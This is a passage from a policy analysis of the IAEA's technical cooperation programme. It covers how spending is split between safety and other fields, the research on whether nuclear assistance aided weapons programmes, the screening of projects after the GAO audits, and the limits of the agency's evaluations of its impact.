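Some very small states could go further and share a radiation regulator. Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines already share an aviation safety regulator. According to the IAEA, the six countries sent 85 people on its courses in 2024 but only six as fellows or scientific visitors. Six complete radiation regulators would be a poor use of so few specialists. A joint regulator could employ experts in medicine, industry and waste, and would lose a smaller share of its expertise when one of them resigned.

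Enforcement would be the hardest part to combine. The governments would have to give the joint regulator legal powers in all six countries, and then accept its decision when it closed a hospital's only X-ray unit. Voters would blame their own government for the closure, which would tempt that government to overrule a regulator based on another island. Each country would also need inspectors who could reach a hospital the same day, and courts willing to uphold their orders.

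## Country requests and safety priorities

A national regulator usually gets help from the IAEA only if its government asks for it. The health ministry also wants help, and its problem is much easier to see. El Salvador, a country of 6.5 million people, has over 9,600 new cancer cases a year, according to the IAEA. A minister can more easily show the benefit of a radiotherapy machine, which treats patients, than of training for an inspector, which prevents accidents.

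A country that requests radiation equipment also needs inspectors for it. But the two requests come from different offices, so a government can easily ask for the equipment and forget the inspectors without deciding that safety is unimportant. The IAEA then has to choose between respecting the request and pressing the government to add something it did not ask for.

### Where the money goes

In 2010, safety reportedly took a slightly larger share of the programme's spending than health and a clearly larger share than agriculture. By 2024 it had fallen behind both, according to figures in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024 Supplement* (2025).

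| Field | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (with security in 2023 and 2024) | 18.4% | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| Health (with nutrition in 2023 and 2024) | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |
| Food and agriculture | 14% | 26.1% | 20.5% |

Safety and security was the fourth-largest field in 2024, just behind "nuclear knowledge development and management". It returned to the top three in 2025, according to the EU.

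The comparison with 2010 is rough because the categories may not match. The recent figures include security, and the IAEA pays for any security work in these projects from a separate Nuclear Security Fund. They also leave out some work that helps safety, such as legal help for the Philippines' nuclear power programme, which an IAEA brochure lists under nuclear knowledge.

Spending on safety can rise even while its share of the total falls. The programme spent just over $93 million in 2007, according to GAO, and €137 million in 2024. The share also depends on spending in other areas. If the agency had spent €10 million less on health in 2024 and the same on everything else, safety's share would have been 16 percent instead of 15.

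The differences between regions are much larger than the changes over time. In this table, Europe includes Türkiye and Central Asia.

| Region, 2024 | Total spending (million euros) | Safety and security | Health and nutrition | Paid from earmarked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 42.8 | 8.2% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 28.9 | 18.4% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26.8 | 18.9% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
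| Europe | 17.1 | 27.0% | 35.8% | 2.5% |

Spending on safety and security averages about 75,000 euros per recipient country in Africa and 140,000 in Europe. African states were furthest behind when the Model Project ended, so its results would suggest the opposite pattern. European regulators have more to oversee, however, including many power reactors. African governments also have urgent reasons to request other kinds of help, and health and food together took 73 percent of spending there.

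Donors' preferences explain only a small part of safety's low share in Africa. Even if none of the earmarked money went to safety, excluding it would raise that share to only about 12 percent, still the lowest of the four regions. Most of the gap must come from what governments requested and what the agency approved.

### The case for following requests

A government that asked for a project is more likely to provide staff and buildings for it, and to repair the equipment later. The IAEA learned this in the 1980s, when many governments ignored its advisory teams. Recipients also pay towards their own projects. The agency billed them about 4.3 million euros for 2024, and some governments added more, which is better evidence of commitment than a signed request. Tanzania contributed about 453,000 euros and Mali 315,000.

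Requests can also follow a country's existing plans. Ahmed (2024), in *Energy from Atom as Pathway to Economic and Technological Developement of Nigeria*, sets out six proposed areas for cooperation in 2024–2029, alongside national policies on health, energy and the economy. Nuclear and radiation safety and nuclear security are listed first, ahead of agriculture and health. A programme that follows requests therefore does not always neglect safety, although the area listed first may not receive the largest budget.

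The political problem with a stricter safety rule is that most of the governments that would have to support it are ones it would restrict. The programme for 2024 and 2025 covered 148 countries and territories, and the agency had about 180 members. Many of the governments covered see access to the technology as a matter of fairness. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reported that Director General Grossi used similar language at the General Conference in September 2026, calling training and technology transfer indispensable for "a level playing field".

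A safety rule can also lead to deaths if it delays treatment. If a new radiotherapy centre would treat 500 people a year and save one in ten of them, opening it a year late would lead to 50 deaths. That is more than twice the 19 deaths among the public on the IAEA's list of radiation accidents up to 1987. The list excludes patients, but a regulator that delays the use of a safe machine over missing paperwork could still do more harm than good.

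### The case for a safety floor

Accidents rarely harm the people who asked for the machine. None of the four people who died in Goiânia had any say in whether the clinic should have a caesium source. A government that chooses the wrong crop-breeding project mostly wastes its own opportunity, but one that accepts a strong radioactive source that nobody will inspect endangers other people without asking them.

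Some of those people live in other countries. Scrap dealers trade across borders, and contaminated steel from the 1983 accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, reached the United States. A neighbouring country has no say in the original request, which weakens the argument that the recipient's priorities should be decisive.

What a government requests also depends on who has influence within it. Regulators tend to be small and new. Where the regulator is part of an atomic energy commission, as Ghana's was until 2015, its request may have to compete with the commission's other requests.

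Safety work is likely to delay treatment only if the government leaves it until the machine is on order, because radiotherapy centres take years to plan and build. According to the IAEA, Papua New Guinea expected to finish its centre by the end of 2024, eleven years after its first cancer review. States took about six years to reach the first Model Project milestone, so a country that started work on its regulator and its centre at the same time could have the regulator ready before the building.

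It makes more sense to require enough safety for the particular technology a country is about to receive, as the Conditions for Assistance do for radioactive sources. A minimum share of spending would be a poor requirement. If every region had to spend 15 percent on safety, Europe could cut its safety work by almost half, while African governments would have to give up cancer or farming projects to pay for courses that their regulators might not have the staff to attend.

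### Getting safety into the request

The Conditions for Assistance can delay a delivery, but they cannot make a government ask for help with its regulator. The agency's staff can suggest such help when they appraise a project, so a proposal for a hospital machine might also include training for the inspector who will license it. This costs little, but staff must tell a health ministry that its proposal is incomplete when the ministry may only want a decision.

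Planning by theme relies less on individual requests. The agency starts with a problem many countries share and invites them to work on it, as it did in the Model Project, so safety does not have to compete with cancer care among each country's priorities. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the agency focuses its safety efforts partly on the technical areas and regions that need them. The low figure for Africa suggests that this principle has had limited influence on the technical cooperation budget.

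Regional projects also suit safety work because they mostly pay for people. In 2024, African countries' own projects spent 71 percent of their money on purchases, while regional projects in Africa spent 79 percent on training, experts and other human resources. A regulator needs trained inspectors more than it needs equipment. It can also send someone to a regional course without taking money from a hospital's project at home.

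Another solution is to pay for the work separately, as is done for security. Because security has its own fund, a government does not have to choose between protecting its radioactive sources from theft and buying a radiotherapy machine. Safety seems to have no such fund within the programme, and relies on the shared fund and extra donations. One reason may be that rich countries fear a stolen source more than a radiation overdose in a foreign hospital.

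### Rays of Hope

The IAEA raises money for expensive equipment through flagship programmes, which also bring in publicity and partners. It listed four in 2023: Rays of Hope for cancer care, Atoms4Food for hunger, ZODIAC for diseases that spread from animals to people, and NUTEC Plastics for plastic pollution. None is mainly about radiation safety.

Rays of Hope is most relevant here because it helps countries obtain radiotherapy. A modern treatment accelerator produces radiation only while it is switched on, so an abandoned one could not cause an accident like the one in Goiânia. But an accelerator that delivers the wrong dose can injure many patients before anyone notices, so someone from outside the hospital should check it.

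The programme involves safety officials early. In late 2022 and early 2023, the IAEA held meetings for eight African countries that were preparing funding proposals for radiotherapy. Radiation safety officials took part, along with others from health, finance, public works and medical physics. The agency advised on radiation safety as well as treatment. This is the right time to involve safety officials because they can still add the cost of shielding, dose checks and inspector training to the proposal.

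It is less clear whether the regulator gets any of the money. The IAEA's account covers who attended the meetings, but not what the proposals would spend on safety. The cancer reviewers' meeting with Papua New Guinea's radiation safety body was encouraging, but it provided no money for an inspector. The main recommendations from the team of 11 cancer professionals that visited El Salvador in 2023 were about coordinating hospital services, collecting data and estimating costs.

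Money for cancer care pays for some safety inside hospitals. Since El Salvador's 2015 review, some of its professionals have enrolled in master's courses in medical physics. Medical physicists protect patients by checking the doses that machines deliver, but they work for the hospital and cannot order it to stop using a machine. Regulators can, but there seems to be no public evidence that Rays of Hope routinely pays to train or equip them.

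### Do earmarked donations change priorities?

Earmarked contributions grew from 15 percent of the programme's new resources in 2015 to 25 percent in 2024, according to the IAEA. The United States and Japan provided 77 percent of the 2024 money from outside the recipient countries. Of the 34.1 million euros earmarked that year, 11.7 million went to the agency's cancer programme, including Rays of Hope. This cancer funding equalled more than half of what the agency spent on safety and security worldwide.

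Malawi, Kenya, Niger and Mauritius accounted for about three-quarters of earmarked spending in Africa in 2024. Malawi received 5.3 million euros of assistance, of which 5 million was earmarked and 4.2 million went on purchases. The agency does not publish each country's spending by field, but a few large radiotherapy projects would produce figures like these.

Recipient governments, as well as foreign donors, can earmark money for projects they choose. Malawi began 2024 with 3.4 million euros in the account for governments that pay towards their own projects, so some of the earmarked spending there may have been its own money. When a government pays for its own machine, that is strong evidence that it considers the machine a priority.

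The donations have probably changed the mix of projects without taking much money away from safety. Payments to the shared fund were about 91 million euros in both 2023 and 2024, while health's share of spending rose by eight percentage points. If donors had paid for cancer care by giving less to the fund, those payments should have fallen.

However, each new machine gives the regulator more to do. If donors doubled the number of radiotherapy centres in a country and its safety budget stayed the same, each inspector would have twice as many centres to visit. A donor that earmarks money for machines therefore makes safety worse unless the regulator has time to spare or somebody pays for more inspectors.

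Fixing this would not have to cost much. Five percent of the 2024 money for the cancer programme would have been about 580,000 euros, roughly eight times what the agency spent on safety and security in the average African country that year. Donors could set that much aside to train and equip the regulators responsible for the new machines. The recipient country would still have to pay its inspectors' salaries, but its health ministry would not have to give up some of the money for a machine to get them trained.

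## Whether the assistance helped weapons programmes

Critics of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme worry that peaceful assistance gives governments some of what they need to build a nuclear weapon. A regulator can keep a country's hospitals and reactors safe without knowing whether the government wants one.

A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Reactors produce plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. These steps are part of the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to managing spent fuel. The IAEA's help with the fuel cycle is therefore more worrying than its help with controlling tsetse flies, but it accounted for less than 6 percent of technical cooperation spending in 2010.

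### Fuel-cycle projects and the pursuit of weapons

Most earlier research looked at nuclear aid between governments, but Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's programme. They collected its projects in individual countries from 1972 onwards and checked which countries sought nuclear weapons in each year up to 2000. Each observation is one country in one year.

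They used logit models, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If p is the probability that a country seeks weapons in a given year, the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the amount of fuel-cycle assistance and x₂ the country's wealth. Each b measures how strongly one factor is associated with seeking weapons when the others stay the same. Adding one unit of x₁ multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e to the power b₁.

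Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving fuel-cycle projects were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and they judged the effect large enough to matter. Once they accounted for these projects, aid from other governments was no longer clearly related to seeking weapons.

The result for bilateral aid is hard to interpret. Governments that sign many cooperation agreements probably also request many IAEA projects, so the estimated effect of one may partly reflect the other. An IAEA project on uranium processing is also more specific than a general cooperation agreement, which may never be acted on.

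### Did the aid or the ambition come first?

Brown and Kaplow proposed that some assistance makes a weapons programme cheaper, so more governments decide to start one. This is plausible, since a country that already has trained chemists and a working laboratory can skip some expensive steps.

But governments choose what to ask the IAEA for. Suppose a government privately decided in 1980 that it might want a bomb, asked the IAEA for help with uranium in 1981, and began a weapons programme in 1984. The data would show assistance followed by a weapons programme, even if the government would have gone ahead without it. Comparing aid with weapons work in later years cannot fully solve this problem, because the government may have been considering a bomb before it asked for aid.

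A better test would compare governments whose requests the agency rejected with those it helped. If both groups later sought weapons equally often, the aid probably made little difference. This comparison would be hard to make, because the agency and the recipient keep proposals confidential while developing them.

The two explanations imply different policies. If fuel-cycle aid causes weapons programmes, the agency should supply less of it. If states that already want weapons request more of it, a request is a useful warning. The agency might then learn more by approving a harmless project and monitoring it closely than by refusing.

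### Cooperation agreements and power reactors

In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann had reached a much less favourable conclusion about bilateral aid. He counted nuclear cooperation agreements between governments and found that countries with more of them were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He concluded that peaceful cooperation had "facilitated—not constrained—nuclear proliferation".

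Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, challenged Fuhrmann's claim, pointing out that statistical work by Philipp Bleek did not support it. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civil nuclear aid were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek doubted that the aid was the reason and suspected that his models had left out some other factor.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller used data from 1954 to 2000 to examine the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek weapons. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51 percent for countries with a power reactor operating or under construction and 0.20 percent for the rest. This difference rests on few cases, since the percentages imply only about four starts in the first group and eleven in the second.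 When Miller counted only operating reactors, the order reversed, with 0.17 percent for countries with one and 0.25 percent for those without.

Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller allowed for this, having or building a power reactor raised the estimated odds of seeking weapons by 40 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Power programmes also made little difference to whether countries that wanted the bomb obtained it. Four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

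Miller acknowledged that his tests had limited statistical power. With about 15 programme starts in nearly half a century, nobody can measure a moderate effect with much confidence, and recoding a single country can change a result. Brown and Kaplow's data start in 1972, so they probably had even fewer cases.

Miller suggested two reasons why power programmes do not lead to more bombs, even though they improve a country's technical ability. First, they attract attention, because a government that buys reactors abroad gives foreign intelligence agencies people and sites to watch, and usually has to accept safeguards. Iraq, Israel and North Korea, which had no power programmes, all hid important weapons work. Second, sanctions would hurt a country with a power programme more. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type, so most of the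 others would have trouble replacing a foreign supplier.

IAEA projects may bring some of the same attention, since foreign experts visit the laboratories. But a few training courses and instruments do not make a country dependent on foreign suppliers the way a power reactor does.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it examines | What it finds |
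|---|---|---|
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects in individual countries, 1972–2000 | Fuel-cycle projects go with seeking weapons |
| Fuhrmann | Nuclear cooperation agreements between governments | More agreements go with seeking weapons |
| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction, 1954–2000 | No clear link with seeking weapons |
| Hymans | Civil nuclear cooperation in one country, Yugoslavia | Cooperation weakened the country's ability to build weapons |

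More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor in the period he covers. He counts them as recipients, while Miller counts them as countries without a power programme. Iraq, Libya and Syria sought weapons without a power programme, so any fuel-cycle help they received from the IAEA would appear only in Brown and Kaplow's data. Power reactors could therefore be fairly harmless while fuel-cycle help is not, especially in a country with no reactors to fuel.

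### Yugoslavia's scientists

Hymans argued that researchers had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the scientists who use it. Foreign suppliers may withhold the practical knowledge that comes from experience, and a badly run organisation may be unable to use what it receives. International cooperation also gives scientists foreign contacts, which can make them less willing to work on a bomb.

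Physicists build international reputations by publishing, but most secret weapons work cannot be published, and many foreign colleagues would disapprove of it. Physicists with contacts abroad can leave, or can complain more safely because another job may be available. If the government responds by spying on its best scientists, more of them may leave, and the rest may stop trusting each other.

Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito was a hard test of this argument. It received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries, mostly before strict controls existed. In 1964 the United States listed it among eleven countries that had, or would soon have, the ability to make nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia did weapons-related work for at least fifteen years but never built a bomb. Hymans concluded that its scientists' foreign ties had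 sped up the programme's collapse.

How researchers classify Yugoslavia affects the statistics. In the data Miller used, the country explored nuclear weapons but never took the larger steps that count as pursuing them. If cooperation stopped some programmes at the exploration stage, a study that counts only pursuit would miss that benefit.

One country cannot show how often this happens. Hymans expected the effect to be strongest in badly managed programmes in developing countries, and weak in very large countries such as China and India, which can lose many scientists and still have enough. Scientists who leave can also come back, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he returned to Pakistan from a job in the Netherlands with stolen nuclear secrets.

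The argument also fits the IAEA's current fellowships less well than it fits the aid Yugoslavia received, because most fellowships are short and most fellows seem to return home. A government seeking weapons would therefore probably keep its trained people.

### Screening projects by title

The statistics cannot show whether the assistance helped weapons programmes, so it matters a great deal whether anyone examines individual projects before they are approved. The US State Department leads a review of proposed IAEA projects for weapons risks, with technical advice from the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. GAO recommended a systematic review in 1997.

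GAO's 2009 audit found that the laboratories and the Department of Energy reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, and that for 1,519 of them, or 97 percent, the reviewers had only the project's title. Even when they had more information, they often lacked the details they needed. For example, a proposal might include a hot cell, which is a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Technicians use hot cells to make medical isotopes for hospitals, but some hot cells would also be useful in a weapons programme, and the reviewers could not tell which without the specifications.

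The reviewers flagged 43 proposals, including some for power reactors, research reactors and nuclear fuel handling. The IAEA approved at least 34 of them. Its staff or its Board turned down four, and GAO did not establish what happened to the other five.

A flag could mean only that the reviewers wanted more information, so these figures do not show that the agency approved 34 dangerous projects. The other 1,522 proposals were not necessarily safe either, since the reviewers had seen little more than titles for most of them. The State Department could document its response to only one of the 43 flagged proposals. Its officials said that other records existed but they could not retrieve them, and that a reorganisation in 2005 had cut the staff working on the IAEA and the NPT from 14 to 5.

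The IAEA's Safeguards Department began reviewing projects in 2004. It examines proposals and every purchase request under projects in progress. This is probably a better check than the American one, because the agency's staff can see the full proposal and may know what inspectors have found in the country. But the IAEA would not tell GAO even how many proposals the department had flagged, so outsiders cannot judge how well the review works.

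The agency also applies safeguards to the material, equipment and facilities it supplies in four sensitive areas: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and handling plutonium. American laboratory officials objected that other assistance could also help a weapons programme. A country that learns to design an ordinary power reactor, for instance, has learned something about designing one that makes plutonium for bombs.

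### Iran's request for Arak

In 2006, Iran asked the programme to help with a research reactor near the town of Arak. The proposal was titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor would use heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Iran said it wanted to make medical isotopes, but a reactor of this type can also produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

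The IAEA's staff supported the request. The United States and other countries objected, and the Board did not approve it. According to GAO, this was the only flagged proposal for which the State Department could document what it had done.

The title may have been honest, because a new reactor does need safety work. But a safer reactor at Arak would have produced just as much plutonium. By refusing, the Board avoided helping Iran build the reactor but gave up a chance to make it safer if Iran built it anyway. The refusal was reasonable in 2006, because the Board had found in 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations.

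American reviewers got more time in 2010, when the IAEA gave its members descriptions of proposals five weeks before the approval meetings instead of the usual two. An Energy Department official told GAO in 2011 that the extra time helped, but that the information was not much more useful and still generally had too little detail to assess the risks reliably. The IAEA had not set up a formal way to share proposals while it was developing them. There seems to be no public account of any later improvement.

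The IAEA and the State Department also tightened their handling of fellows. The 2009 audit had found that the agency did not systematically check whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work. In early 2011 the agency launched an online system for keeping in touch with them, but it depends on fellows choosing to report where they are. The State Department adopted written rules against accepting fellows for nuclear studies from countries it lists as sponsors of terrorism. Of the 1,022 fellows who studied in the United States between 1997 and 2007, 23 came from those countries or from states outside the NPT, and those 23 studied subjects that included insects and soil.

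### Conditions on safety, but not on treaty membership

The programme spent about $24.6 million on India, Israel and Pakistan between 1997 and 2007, although none of them had joined the NPT. Pakistan received 70 percent of the money. Projects in Israel and Pakistan included controlling fruit flies, improving nuclear medicine and making nuclear work safer.

An audit found that 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force received $6.7 million in 2007, about 7 percent of that year's assistance. Such an agreement lets the IAEA check all the nuclear material a country declares. Thirteen of the 17 were NPT members that had missed the treaty's deadline for concluding one. Some, such as Chad and Gabon, probably had little nuclear material to check. The audit also found that 46 percent of assistance went to states and territories without an additional protocol,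 which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work, but many of these countries also had no suspected weapons programme.

The agency also did not automatically stop assistance to countries under suspicion. The head of the technical cooperation programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict its projects there until February 2007, after a UN Security Council resolution. In 2008 the Board approved a study for a nuclear power plant in Syria while the agency was still investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States allowed the project to proceed after the agency promised to monitor it closely.

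This evidence does not prove that any project helped anyone build a weapon. The State Department said that no project in Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had been shown to contribute to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be completely confident that none had contributed.

The agency had a firmer rule about safety than about weapons. Under the Conditions for Assistance, Pakistan had to show adequate safety before the IAEA would buy it a cobalt source for a hospital. It also had to promise peaceful use and accept any safeguards that applied to the project, but it did not have to join the NPT or open all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

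One reason is that the agency is older than the NPT, and India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the treaty, had joined the agency before the treaty took effect. A safety rule is also easier to defend politically, because a government can meet it by passing laws and hiring inspectors. A rule requiring NPT membership would have excluded those three states unless they reversed a central part of their defence policy.

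Commercial suppliers put safeguards ahead of safety, the opposite of the IAEA's priorities. The Conditions for Assistance did not apply to their sales of radioactive sources. But the United States has required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities since 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include most major exporters, adopted the same condition in 1992. In 2007 the State Department reported that three IAEA projects for Iran's Bushehr power plant involved technology that the group's members would have refused to supply directly.

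The IAEA could close this gap without cutting off most of its assistance. Requiring an additional protocol for every project would have stopped nearly half of the 2007 programme, including work on cancer and farming. A narrower rule could follow the Conditions for Assistance and apply only to the technology requested. A country would then need full safeguards and an additional protocol before receiving help with the fuel cycle or a research reactor. IAEA officials told GAO that member states would have to approve any link between assistance and a country's safeguards status. IAEA staff would also have to classify projects by what they involve, since Iran's request for Arak could have passed as safety work.

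## What evaluations could and could not show

The research on weapons programmes at least compares countries that received certain kinds of assistance with countries that did not. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for radiation safety. The claim that IAEA assistance made countries safer rests mostly on the agency's own records, a few audits, and the Model Project grades that the agency gave to states it was helping.

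### Counting deliveries

The IAEA publishes a statistical supplement to its yearly report on the Technical Cooperation Programme. The 2024 supplement covers income, spending compared with the year's budget, and "non-financial indicators". The agency also counts the fellows it sends abroad, the courses it runs and the experts it hires.

Donors need these figures to check that the agency did what it promised, but the figures cover only delivery. For a training course to make a hospital safer, the inspector has to learn the material, stay in the job, get into the hospital, find the fault and make the hospital fix it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, only about a third of the training leads to a repair. Equipment has the same problem, since some Model Project countries lacked suitable buildings for the instruments they received.

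The counts can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, as they did during the pandemic.

### The American audit of 2009

GAO originally planned to assess how much the programme had contributed to the safety and security of nuclear installations, and its staff picked a sample of projects to examine. The IAEA then gave them no opportunity to interview the officials who oversaw those projects, and GAO dropped the question. The sample was not random, so the interviews would have produced case studies rather than a measurement of the programme's effect, but even those would have given the public more evidence than it has now.

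GAO also reviewed the 12 performance indicators the IAEA had for the programme under a 2002 strategy. In 2006 the agency reported that it had met six, missed one and been unable to measure another, and it gave no assessment of the other four. Meeting all 12 would have shown little about safety. One indicator, for example, was whether more states were paying their full share of the Technical Cooperation Fund. Another was whether projects had created new partnerships with development organisations, but the agency had not specified how many.

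GAO thought the agency could instead count extra cancer patients treated or new nuclear safety regulations issued. Counting regulations would have been an improvement, although the Model Project showed that governments often pass rules they do not enforce. IAEA officials agreed that the indicators were out of date, but in 2009 they had still not replaced them.

The IAEA's internal auditor had found similar weaknesses in 2007. In the sample of projects it reviewed, almost half of the indicators had no baseline measurement from before the project, and half had no target. If 60 percent of a country's hospitals keep proper dose records when a project ends, for example, evaluators cannot tell whether the project achieved anything unless they know the percentage at the start.

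The agency also made no assessments two, three or five years after a project ended. This is a serious gap for safety work, because often no one can tell whether a regulator works until after the project ends.

### When a country no longer needs help

The IAEA had no policy for deciding when a country should stop receiving assistance. In 2007, 13 high-income states, including Israel, Portugal and Saudi Arabia, received $3.8 million, or 4 percent of the programme's spending. The head of the programme told GAO that the agency did not seek to end assistance to any country, however rich. Other IAEA officials liked the idea of setting criteria for when assistance should end.

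There is a reasonable case for keeping richer states in the programme. They can teach their neighbours, and IAEA officials said that assistance kept countries involved in the agency, including in safeguards. The officials suggested cutting a rich state's national projects while keeping it in regional ones. But income is a poor guide to safety, as Japan's experience before Fukushima showed. Assessing each field separately would make more sense. A country could then stop receiving help with farming and still get a review of its regulator.

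GAO made a much harsher proposal for states that did not pay their share of the fund, suggesting that the agency cut their assistance by the percentage left unpaid. A state that paid nothing would lose all its assistance. That could end training for some of the weakest regulators in order to collect very small sums.

### What had changed by 2011

In March 2011, GAO told Congress that the State Department and the IAEA had reported progress on seven of GAO's ten recommendations. The IAEA had cut its fields of activity from 140 to 30 and was developing standard indicators for each. It promised to monitor results more closely in the projects for 2012 and 2013. It had also limited each country to eight active projects. That should make projects easier to supervise, but a government limited to eight might leave out the one its regulator requested.

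The seven did not include criteria for graduating richer states. IAEA officials supported phasing out assistance to highly developed countries, but said this could require a decision by the agency's governing bodies. GAO did not have time to verify the IAEA's account of its progress, so the testimony is better evidence of what the IAEA intended than of what it did.

### The agency's own evaluators

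The Office of Internal Oversight Services, the IAEA's internal auditor, also evaluates the agency's programmes. It has six permanent evaluation staff, according to the United Nations Evaluation Group's *Institution Background*. They cover the whole agency, whose Technical Cooperation Programme alone had 1,290 projects under way in 2008.

Evaluators choose their subjects partly based on risks, large areas of spending and gaps in the evidence, according to UNEG's *International Atomic Energy Agency*. Member states and IAEA managers can make suggestions, but the Director General approves the plan and so has some control over which questions the evaluators ask. However, the director of the evaluation office has unrestricted access to the Board of Governors, which provides some protection.

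The office completed 12 audits and reviews in 2021, according to the IAEA's *2021 Internal Audit, Management Services and Investigations Report* (2022). Four were country-level reviews that combined evaluation with audit, and a fifth brought those four together for the Board's technical cooperation committee. Reviewing a whole country is a promising way to study safety because evaluators can follow one regulator through several projects and see what remains afterward.

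The other seven dealt with how the agency runs itself. Auditors looked at areas including recruitment, bank accounts, purchases of up to 3,000 euros and the staff shop, and graded most of them on how well the agency managed risks and controlled its work. Five needed some improvement, and small purchases needed major improvement. The grades help protect donors' money, but they don't measure whether the agency's projects had any effect on safety.

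The office had also planned to audit how the agency managed projects funded with extrabudgetary money. It folded that audit into advisory work on partnerships and fundraising, which is a poor substitute for auditing how the agency spends the money. More work was to follow in 2022.

Outside checks have similar limits. An external auditor reports on the agency's finances, and the IAEA's 2024 accounts include such a report. Donors also comment on the internal evaluations. Speaking for the United States, Hayden (2020), in *IAEA TACC, Agenda Item 4*, praised that year's evaluation of technical cooperation and urged the agency to carry out the recommendations.

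In 2007, an independent evaluation of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) concluded that FAO's joint work with the IAEA on nuclear techniques in farming no longer gave a high return. According to GAO, the evaluators recommended that FAO stop funding the joint unit. They could recommend this because they were asking whether FAO could spend its money better elsewhere. The IAEA's evaluators seldom have reason to ask that about nuclear techniques, since promoting them is the agency's job.

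### The impact studies in Asia

The most ambitious attempts to measure results come from the RCA, the regional agreement for Asia and the Pacific. The RCA's 2009 survey asked members only for their views, and Easey found that most respondents reported benefits. For the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, the IAEA commissioned outside evaluators to estimate the monetary value of RCA projects.

*Social and Economic Impact Assessment of Mutation Breeding in Crops* (King, McKegg and colleagues, 2020) studied projects that expose seeds or plant tissue to radiation and select plants with useful new traits. It estimated that every euro spent between 2000 and 2019 produced 11.1 euros in benefits, with a likely range of 5.8 to 15.9.

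This figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the RCA, based on the judgment of plant breeding experts in the participating countries. Experts in five countries said the RCA had led to varieties that would not otherwise exist, experts in ten said it had sped up the work, and experts in seven said it had made no significant difference.

If the RCA only sped up a variety, the researchers assumed that farmers would have gained just as much without it, but later. The benefit then comes entirely from having the gains sooner. If the gains are worth B when they arrive on time, r is the yearly discount rate and the RCA saved k years, the benefit is

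B × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^k)

At a discount rate of 5 percent, saving three years is worth about 14 percent of B, and saving six years about 25 percent. An expert who guesses six years instead of three therefore nearly doubles the estimated benefit, and nobody can observe how many years were actually saved.

The estimate also rests on few crops. The researchers identified 25 varieties in commercial production but credited the RCA with benefits from only six. Two of those, mungbean and soybean in Thailand, made up about 95 percent of the area planted with the six, so the result may depend heavily on what the Thai experts said.

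*Social and Economic Impact Assessment of the RCA Programme* (King, McKegg and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method for non-destructive testing, which checks things such as pipeline welds for flaws without damaging them. It estimated a return of 1.20 euros for each euro spent, with a likely range of 0.3 to 3.7. Benefits exceeded costs in 63 percent of the scenarios, so the projects may well have lost money.

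Here the experts estimated how much sooner their countries had adopted the technology. From their answers, the researchers calculated that an average of 344 more inspectors were at work than there would have been without the RCA. They then multiplied the number of extra inspectors by their working hours, the hourly price of an inspection and the profit margin. This method gives an inspection that prevents a gas explosion no more value than one that finds nothing. King and colleagues called their estimate conservative because it left out wider benefits, including better health and safety.

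The experts who answered the surveys worked in the fields that the projects supported, so they had a reason to answer favorably. Still, experts in 30 percent of the countries surveyed about testing said that the RCA had not sped up adoption at all, so the answers were not simply biased in its favor. Comparing countries in the RCA with similar countries outside it would have provided more convincing evidence.

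The choice of subjects is a bigger problem for judging the whole programme. According to the RCA's anniversary website, the studies focused on technologies that had "brought notable achievements". A high return on a technology chosen for its success is weak evidence of how the average project performed. Both studies also include a warning not to use the results to decide on the RCA's future or size, the decisions a donor would most want help with.

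The series has continued with two IAEA studies, *Social and Economic Impact Assessment of Food Safety Projects under the RCA* (2025) and one on air quality monitoring, but none of the four studies is about radiation regulators.

### Why safety is hard to measure

Serious accidents are too rare for evaluators to judge a safety programme by counting them. Suppose 90 countries each have a 1 percent chance of a serious radiation accident every year. Over ten years, they would have nine accidents on average. If a programme halved the risk, the average would fall to 4.5. But even without the programme, there would be a 5.5 percent chance of four or fewer accidents, so an evaluator using the usual 5 percent threshold would need to see three or fewer to conclude that the programme had worked. A programme that really halved the risk would pass that test only about a third of the time. Judging by the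 IAEA's list of fatal accidents, the real accident rate is probably much lower than in this example.

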